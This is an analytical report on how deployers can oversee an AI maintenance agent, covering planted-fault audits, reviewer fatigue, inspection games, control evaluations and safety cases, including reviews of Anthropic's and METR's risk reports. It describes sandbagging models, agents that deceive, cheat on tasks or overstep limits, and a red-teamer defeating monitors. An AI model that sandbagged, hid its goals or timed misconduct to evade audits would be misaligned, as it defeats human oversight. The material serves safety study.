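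The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Engineers who catch 95% of mistyped settings may miss most broken backups, so the company needs to plant both. Planting harmless changes that look suspicious also helps, because it identifies engineers who catch every planted fault simply by rejecting everything.

AISI has applied the same idea to whole models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study AISI announced on 9 December 2025, tested ways of detecting "sandbagging", which means hiding one's abilities during an evaluation. In the game, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might mislead an investigator. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

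After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

In the first phase, the auditing team accused four of the five models of sandbagging, but only one of those four was guilty. Two of the five were guilty overall, so an accused model was less likely to be guilty than one picked at random. Five models are too few to generalize from, and Taylor and colleagues say their results cannot provide a detection rate. The models may also have been harder to detect than ones that learned to underperform by accident, because the team that built them trained them directly to do so. Still, the auditing team knew that some of the models might be sandbagging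 and spent weeks of working time looking for it. A deployer should be reluctant to assume that an auditor would notice a model hiding its abilities unless that auditor has already succeeded in a similar test.

Training worked better for correcting sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on one correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model showed its full ability on that test. But some harmless models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Models that sandbag to pursue their own aims might be harder to correct than the ones in the study.

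### How reviewers change over time

An auditor who does well in one test may do worse a year later. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. It cites studies in which people who used automated systems for long periods lost skill, became less vigilant and accepted wrong suggestions.

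*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. About one in every 1,700 changes the maintenance agent proposed last year was bad. At that rate, an engineer who reviewed 50 changes a week would see a bad one about every eight months.

The largest body of direct evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers approved about 28% of the agents' code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in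 general.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were most likely approving out of habit, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and that the agents may have improved. The fall in comments is weak evidence of habit, because better code would also need fewer comments. Stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date, whereas improvements to the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Even so, experienced reviewers may have learned which of the agents' work was sound. Planted faults could help separate these explanations, since a reviewer who had become careless would miss more of them.

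Some reduction in checking is reasonable. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some described approving an agent's actions, or repeatedly asking it to fix something, without really thinking about the content. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

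The number of requests a reviewer receives also matters. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation requests and stop examining them, as a core weakness of human oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that someone who must approve hundreds of routine actions is more likely to miss a malicious one than someone asked only five times. Its results come from modelling, not from experiments with people.

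For the $5,000 it now spends on 1,000 five-minute reviews, the company could have its engineers review a sample of 50 changes for 100 minutes each. The longer reviews would stop fewer bad changes unless the engineers now catch fewer than 5% of them, because 95% of the changes would go through unchecked. But they could give a much better estimate of how often the agent fails, and of which kinds of failure the short reviews miss.

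Proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a second check on anyone who approves many changes in a row. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may aim for good scores instead of reviewing well. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, it argues that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way.

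Planted faults give the engineers practice and measure their sensitivity. For example, the company could apply Wald's test to the results to tell whether that sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 60%. With 5% error limits, three misses in a row at the start of the test would signal a fall. Detecting a real fall of that size would typically take about ten planted faults, or five weeks at two a week.

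### Whether audits deter misconduct

An audit might also prevent misconduct if the agent expects it. Game theorists study this possibility in "inspection games", in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey the field, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. Let *G* be the gain from undetected misconduct, *L* the loss if the inspector detects it, and *q* the probability of detection. Misconduct doesn't pay if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

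*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for states that have signed an arms control treaty. With the company's weekly audit, where *q* is 3.5%, the loss would have to be about 28 times the gain. A large enough penalty can therefore make up for infrequent checks.

The checks also have to be unpredictable. In a simple model of ticket inspection, a passenger has nothing to gain by travelling without a ticket if the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors would have to check 5% of passengers. Avenhaus reports that the real figures for Munich roughly satisfied this formula, yet the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

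*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a related problem, in which the other side can count the inspector's visits. If the company always checks exactly 50 changes a week, an agent that has counted 50 checks by Thursday can predict that there will be no more until Monday. Checking each change with an independent 5% probability would prevent this.

A larger penalty doesn't necessarily reduce misconduct. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to one AI system that does a task and another that audits it. A larger penalty makes the auditor check less often, and the rate of misconduct stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's own gains and losses. The auditor can avoid this by committing to a rate of inspection in advance. In *Audit Games* (2013), which uses the example of a hospital checking which patient records its staff have opened,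 an auditor who commits does better than in any equilibrium without commitment. The company could commit by having a program select the changes at random, so that busy engineers cannot quietly check fewer.

All of this assumes that the agent loses something it cares about if it is caught. The company can shut an agent down, retrain it or restrict its access, but the agent may not care about any of these. If *L* is zero, the left side of the condition is zero, and an audit that might miss the misconduct cannot deter an agent that stands to gain from it. An audit next week might not deter an agent that cares only about completing its current task.

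A strategic agent with long-term aims has something to lose from shutdown, but the threat may only persuade it to wait for a better opportunity. If it aims to destroy the customer database, shutting it down afterwards takes away nothing it still wants, so the threat is least effective against the most harmful act. An agent that can predict which changes its reviewers will inspect may also move its misconduct elsewhere, a risk that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises.

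Observation affects what some models do. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated less on a task labelled as part of a benchmark, but that result does not show that the prospect of a penalty caused the change. A cautious company would therefore assume that its audits do not deter the agent, and would value them only for the failures they are likely to catch.

Audits are more likely to influence the developer. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that sampling encourages suppliers to improve their work, because they have to take back failed batches. The company could get a similar effect from a contract that makes the developer pay for each bad change an audit finds.

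## Testing whether safeguards would hold against a hostile agent

A strategic agent can keep a clean record, and the prospect of an audit may not deter it. A deployer that cannot rule out such an agent can still find out how much harm it could do. In a control evaluation, a red team of testers acts as an agent that wants to cause a particular harm, and the deployer counts how often its safeguards stop the team.

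*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind this. The developer assumes that some of its AI systems will follow the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe, and then tries to show that the strategy would fail. The developer claims only that the systems can't cause the harm with the safeguards in place, and they may well be able to without them.

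### The case for assuming the worst

Suppose the company wants to replace its engineers' approvals with automatic safeguards. A red team makes 100 attempts to destroy the customer database on a copy of the company's systems, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that such an attempt would succeed at most 3% of the time. At that rate, the safeguards would be about as good as the engineers, who let through one bad change in 30, and the expected cost of an attempt would be at most $1.5 million.

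The company would need 577 years of clean operation before the agent's record could set a useful limit on the risk of disaster. A control evaluation is much faster because every trial includes an attempt to cause the disaster, whereas ordinary work may include none for years.

The 3% limit also holds whatever the agent's motives are, so a manager who thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is hostile and one who thinks there is a 50% chance can both accept it. No clean record could make them agree on that chance. They would still disagree about the expected loss from a single attempt, which is at most $75,000 for the first manager and $750,000 for the second, but better safeguards make that disagreement less important. After about 580 failed attempts, the limit would keep the expected loss below $260,000, the cost of a year's approvals, even if the agent were certain to attack once.

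Some safeguards also help with honest mistakes. A block on deleting backups works whether the agent is hostile or careless.

These figures depend on four premises: the testers are at least as capable as the agent, the test resembles real use, the safeguards work in practice as they did in the test, and the harms tested are the ones that matter. If the company is 90% confident in each, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 60%.

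### Whether the testers are as able as the agent

The rule of three treats the 100 attempts as a random sample of what the agent might try, but a capable agent would not choose at random. If 99 of its options would fail and one would always work, it would look for the one that works. A red team that overlooked that option would report that every attack failed.

Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the agent at finding ways to cause harm. The testers can study the safeguards in private, try again after each failure and use AI to help them, while a real agent may get only one attempt. If testers who know exactly how the safeguards work still cannot get past them, an agent without that knowledge will probably fail too.

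As agents improve, it becomes harder to argue that safeguards would hold. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which considers agents that might manipulate people, concludes that once an agent's abilities are comparable to those of human experts, developers will struggle to show that a red team has found the worst the agent could do. Clymer and colleagues add that a system capable of superhuman work might also make superhuman plans for evading its safeguards, unless it can't devote enough of its computing power to planning.

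The company could instead instruct the agent's own model to play the attacker. This attacker matches the agent's ability only if the model does its best, and a strategic model might hold back to make the safeguards look stronger. Clymer and colleagues suggest training the model on demonstrations of the relevant skills to bring out any it is hiding. This kind of training worked on the purpose-built models in AISI's sandbagging study.

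The choice of attacker can greatly change a test's result. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. In the simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), automated testers given different instructions produced different attacks and uncovered different harms. A company could use several teams with different instructions. It could also leave a known gap in a test copy of its safeguards and see which teams find it, much as it planted faults to measure its auditors.

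### Whether the test resembles real use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a model with the same access it has in real use. If the real maintenance agent can reach a backup server that the test copy can't, the company has no evidence about attacks through that server. It also has no evidence about attacks that use permissions the agent receives after the test.

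The usual behavior of human reviewers is harder to reproduce in a test. During a test they may see several attacks a day and know that more are coming. In ordinary work they could go for years without seeing one, and their attention may fade.

Testers also have few real cases to compare their attacks with, so they can't easily tell whether those attacks resemble what a hostile agent would do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines how well existing evaluations measure properties such as a model's awareness of its situation. It omits one standard check, comparison with a validated measure, because no such measure exists. Testers can copy some real cases from recent incidents, but these include only agents that somebody caught.

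### Whether the safeguards work in practice

A monitor that did well in testing gives no protection on a server where it isn't installed. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) divides the claim that monitoring works into smaller claims, which independent evaluators could test from inside the developer. These include the claims that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses agents internally, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the developer can trust the monitors themselves.

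Developers often build monitors from their own AI models, and Clymer and colleagues point out that the reliability of such a monitor needs a separate argument. A control evaluation that assumes nothing about the agent's motives can therefore still depend on an assumption about the monitor's motives. If the agent and the monitor use the same underlying model, a company that distrusts the agent has reason to distrust the monitor too. A fixed rule, such as one against deleting backups, doesn't raise this problem.

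Someone must also act on the alarms. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and nobody shuts the agent down after the first attempt, it would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), suggests two kinds of evidence. Either the system blocks flagged actions outright, or studies show that people with the right expertise reliably understand the flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. The evaluation commends OpenAI for describing such tests but objects that OpenAI lists them only as possibilities.

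A deployer might argue instead that ordinary management controls human employees well enough and should therefore control agents too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds three assumptions in Google DeepMind's version of this argument: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that agents will receive at least as much oversight as people do, and that agents are similar enough to people for the comparison to work. The review treats the argument as at most a plausible starting point.

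A real breach is stronger evidence about whether safeguards hold than a good test result. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its tests. It tightened controls on internet access and reassessed how it designs evaluations before resuming most of the paused evaluations.

### Which harms the test covers

A red team that tries and fails to destroy a database has not shown that the agent couldn't steal its contents. The company should list the harms it cares about before testing begins, and ask people outside the project what is missing. Its conclusion should cover only the harms on that list. The DeepMind review found a conclusion that was too broad. The headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but the argument covered only severe harm from scheming, in which a model covertly pursues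 aims of its own.

Safeguards can't intercept some harms. If the agent recommends a backup system with a flaw that no engineer or monitor can recognise, for example, there is no suspicious action to block. Delaney and colleagues raise a similar concern that the effects of sabotaging AI research could build up over time and be hard to detect. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

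Safeguards also protect only the systems they run on. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that define it, could run the model without the safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues make securing the weights a precondition of any control argument.

### How long the result lasts

Delaney and colleagues divide the risk from an agent into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities the agent would need to cause harm covertly, motive is its inclination to do so, and opportunity is the chance to do so that remains despite the safeguards and the limits on its permissions. Arguments that an agent lacks the means are the most likely to fail over time. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity are strongest when testers regularly attack the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to matter most in the long run, because they consider safeguards alone a fragile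 defence against a powerful agent with bad aims.

A control evaluation depends on both the agent's abilities and the safeguards around it, so a model upgrade can make the result obsolete even if the safeguards stay the same. The company would then have to test again with a stronger opponent. It may also become harder to check that the opponent is strong enough. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

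*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated part of this difficulty. Control arguments then had no well-established methods, and nobody had tested them under real conditions. More would be at stake by the time developers relied on them.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would survive the companies' attempts to find it and shut it down.

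Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which confidential details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed whole companies so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, without waiting for a new model's release.

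METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

The evidence on agents' motives was mixed. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Cheating on a task is some evidence that an agent will break rules, but much weaker evidence that it would try to escape human control.

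On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that an attacker could disable or fool them. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The researcher was a stronger opponent than the agents in this respect, which made the test cautious. But METR's reassurance depends on agents needing readable reasoning, and the trends Taylor and colleagues reported in December make it doubtful that agents will keep needing it.

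METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

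The conclusion applies only to rogue deployments inside four companies during four weeks, so a company that buys an agent can't use this conclusion to judge whether the agent might delete a database. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact confidential information or leave the project silently before agreeing to any disclosure. Companies are more likely to use such terms to withhold bad news than good news, so the terms give more reason to doubt the reassuring part of METR's conclusion than the worrying part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, but stood by its findings. It also said that the companies had made no redactions important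 to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

METR had less access for a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not test the company's safeguards themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

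Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators' reasoning, and AI companies would find it much harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

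## How a safety case sets out the argument for deployment

A company with a year's records, some audit results and a red team's failed attacks still has to explain why this evidence justifies ending the approvals. A safety case is that explanation in writing. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, links their development to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. Railways, carmakers and medical device makers now use them too.

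### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim about one system in one use. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump that is claimed to be "adequately safe for routine use". The developer has to say which pump this means, what counts as routine, and what "adequately safe" requires, which here is that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The developer then lists the hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection), makes a subclaim about each, and keeps dividing the subclaims until each one can be supported directly with evidence.

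The philosopher Stephen Toulmin pointed out in the 1950s that evidence supports a claim only through some reason that connects the two. A clean test result supports the claim that a pump is safe if the test resembles real use. Such reasons have exceptions, and a *defeater* is anything that would undo the inference. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting a claim from undercutting it. Suppose a company claims that its agent never damages backups, and its evidence is that nobody has complained. Finding a backup that the agent damaged rebuts the claim. Finding that nobody has tested the backups since March only undercuts it, because the claim may still be true but the lack of complaints no longer supports it.

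Hawkins also recommends keeping the argument about hazards separate from the reasons for believing the evidence, such as the competence of the people who ran a test. When developers mix the two, the result is often long and rambling, and readers can't find the main argument. Many developers draw the argument as a diagram in a standard notation, with each claim in a box above whatever supports it.

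### A short case for the maintenance agent

Suppose 40,000 of last year's 52,000 changes were routine software updates, and all 30 of the agent's bad changes came from other work. The company proposes to end approvals for routine updates only. Its top claim could be that the current version of the agent can install these updates without approval for the next six months, with at most one ordinary bad change in 10,000 and no realistic way to destroy the customer database and its backups.

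| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one routine update in 10,000 goes wrong | 40,000 updates without a noticed failure, and planted faults showing that engineers catch at least 75% of bad updates | The planted faults were easier to spot than real ones |
| The agent cannot destroy both the database and its backups | The agent has no access to the backup server, and a red team failed in 100 attempts | The agent receives new permissions, or the test copy lacked a route that exists in the real systems |
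| The company would notice trouble soon enough to restore approvals | Logs go to a machine the agent cannot reach, and engineers audit a weekly sample | Nobody is on duty to act on an alarm |

The figure of one in 10,000 comes from the rule of three, corrected for failures that engineers miss: 3/(40,000 × 0.75). The case also assumes that the developer will not replace the underlying model during the six months, and that the coming updates will resemble last year's.

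The evidence about ordinary failures comes from a period when engineers were watching, so it would not hold for a strategic agent. The evidence about the database does not depend on the agent's aims, because the red team assumed hostile ones. If the agent turned out to be strategic, the company could suffer a run of ordinary bad changes before restoring the approvals, but it should not lose the database.

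A good reviewer would find gaps in this case. It includes no argument that the list of hazards is complete, although an update could expose customers' data, or a criminal could tamper with an update before the agent installs it. Clymer and colleagues would also ask what several systems could do together. An agent without access to the backup server might get the backups deleted by asking an agent that has access.

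The reviewer should also ask why the company chose routine updates. If it picked them because they had a clean record, the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the company had sorted 40,000 changes into 20 equal groups, and the agent's true failure rate was 1 in 1,000 in every group. About three of the groups would have had no failures, by chance. The case would be stronger if the company had judged updates to be the safest work before it looked at the results.

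### Four kinds of argument and how they depend on capability

Clymer and colleagues divide arguments for an AI system's safety into four types: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Testers devise simpler tasks that any system capable of the harm should be able to do, train the system to do them, and show that it still fails. The argument no longer holds once the system becomes capable enough. It never applied to the maintenance agent and the customer database, because an agent that can administer a database can usually delete it.

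A control argument relies on the safeguards, as tested in a control evaluation. It can still hold if the agent becomes somewhat more capable, as long as the safeguards and the red team improve to match.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system would not cause the harm even if it could. This doesn't depend on the system being weak, so in principle the argument could apply to a very capable one. But the evidence becomes harder to interpret as capability grows, because a more capable system may be better at recognising tests. Testers may also miss rare inputs that set off dangerous behaviour. Clymer and colleagues consider two ways to address these problems. A developer could show that the system is not just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or could determine from its internal states whether it represents its own actions as harmful. They expect both will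 probably need fundamental research advances.

A deference argument relies on AI advisors that judge the system to be safe. Unlike the other types, it needs high capability, because the advisors must judge at least as reliably as human experts. It also needs an argument that the advisors are trustworthy. If the company asked the maintenance agent's own model whether the agent was safe, the answer would be weak evidence unless the company already had good reason to trust that model.

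Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference as AI systems improve. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None of the arguments got full marks on all three.

Anthropic's reports suggest that this shift has begun. The *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, opened its argument with the model's weak reliability on highly complex tasks. The report on Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, opened with the model's goals and ended with the limits of its abilities.

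### Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* has most of the parts of a safety case. Its top claim is that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report does not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model's help.

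Four general claims support this conclusion:

- A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal states and monitoring of early use, found no such goals.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
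- The model's limited ability to reason without writing, and to carry out complex long-term plans, makes ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

The claims about training and the assessment are part of a trustworthiness argument. The claim about hiding goals is an inability argument, which supports the trustworthiness argument because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have faked it. The claim about reasoning and planning supports a control argument. Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient by itself to rule out dangerous goals.

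Anthropic supports the claim about hiding goals with SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning, and in 16% when it could not reason in writing. If attempts were independent, a plan that needed five successes would work about once in 5,000 times, but a plan that needed only one would work nearly one time in five. The result is therefore more reassuring about long sabotage campaigns than about deleting a database, which might take a single act.

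Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models that its researchers had deliberately misaligned. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. However, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and AISI's auditors did much worse in their sandbagging game. Anthropic also had not repeated all of its exercises with its most capable models, which would be the best at avoiding detection.

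The report then considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company or planting hidden weaknesses in code. For each route, it rates how much protection comes from the model's lack of harmful aims and how much from monitoring. In one route, the model repeatedly does safety research slightly badly. Each act would be simple and easy to mistake for incompetence, so Anthropic rates monitoring as weak protection and relies mainly on the model's lack of harmful aims.

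Anthropic also lists events that would cast doubt on the argument, which makes the report more useful than a conclusion alone. These include a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, or a new model whose reasoning improved as much as that of frontier models did in about three months of early 2025. At that rate of progress, the argument could need new evidence within months of publication.

### What METR made of the argument

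METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026, after reading an unredacted draft of the report and asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the top claim and three of the four general claims, but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide misaligned goals.

METR's main concern was that the model might recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of minor misconduct that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. While measuring the length of task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

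This doubt most affects Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes: doing safety research badly, poisoning the training data of future models, and influencing decisions in governments. These arguments depend most heavily on the model's lack of harmful aims, so METR found them weaker and only "mostly" agreed with them. It fully agreed with the other five.

METR's agreement with the top claim also depended on evidence from outside the report. The model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR would have been less confident without that record.

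Another weak point was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was the main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR pointed out in its review that three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible, and that all five gave negative answers only after Anthropic followed up with them.

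The same survey was central to the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That section argues that Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, so the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

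METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have given the most reassuring answer available. They also knew from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic then followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and one of the five it contacted never directly answered the question.

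METR also found a gap in the reasoning. An AI system could run every experiment and analyse every result while people chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up AI development enough to cause the dangers the section describes.

This document updates METR's review to account for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one employee had not directly answered, and would describe the tool improvements in the survey question as "modest". METR therefore removed one significant objection and one minor one. The corrections made the description of the survey more accurate but did not improve the survey itself, and METR still called the evidence inadequate. METR recommended that readers use the original review.

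In METR's view, a company that had accepted Anthropic's conclusion in February because of that section would have been right, but without good enough grounds. The same kind of survey could be just as reassuring about a dangerous model, so this weakness matters for the next decision.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's report, which says the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. The report blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People had relied on this record in place of the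 search for hazards that the safety case was supposed to involve.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he says that the Royal Air Force personnel who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and that few knew it existed. The manufacturers wrote it, and officials signed it off during a slide presentation. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He calls the result "paper safety", and thinks such documents had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence.

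Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for research on accidents, makes the more general criticism that a team trying to show a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Anthropic's survey shows how the bias can enter unintentionally. The company questioned the five answers that suggested danger, but not the eleven that suggested safety.

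In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) preferred rules that require a specific process. A developer that must follow the process can't choose which information to give the regulator. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, engineers who help to certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that the bias is harmless in fields with less experience. Leveson's remedy is also hard to apply fully to AI agents, because nobody yet knows which tests a complete process should contain. Regulators could still require developers to report every result from existing tests.

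Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the common objection that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, because it rests on a false premise, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. His inquiry recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and a new name, "risk cases". At the company, this would mean having the engineers who now approve the agent's changes help write the case, since they know which changes nearly went wrong.

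### Arguing about a system that might work against the argument

Unlike the Nimrod's dangerous fuel pipe, a strategic agent might search for gaps in its safety case. Engineers who overlook a hazard in an ordinary machine may be lucky and never encounter it, but they could not count on such luck with a strategic agent.

Publishing the details of gaps in monitoring would let outsiders challenge a safety case, but it could also teach a future model how to evade the monitors. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that the company's monitoring has gaps, but only the unredacted version describes them. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that the company wanted to keep the details out of search indexes and training data. The commentary calls this reasonable, but still a notable loss of transparency.

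Engineers have usually addressed accidents in safety cases and attackers in security cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that the two developed as different fields and are not straightforward to combine. For AI agents they overlap, because the same agent could cause both an accident and an attack. A control argument deals with this by assuming an attacker from the start, but Anthropic relies largely on the claim that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals and could not hide them if it did. METR's doubt about whether the model could hide its goals is therefore more serious than an objection to one of the eight routes.

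### Whether AI developers have borrowed the right method

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue instead that AI researchers have taken the name of the safety case from older industries but left out much of the method. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because they passed their final tests.

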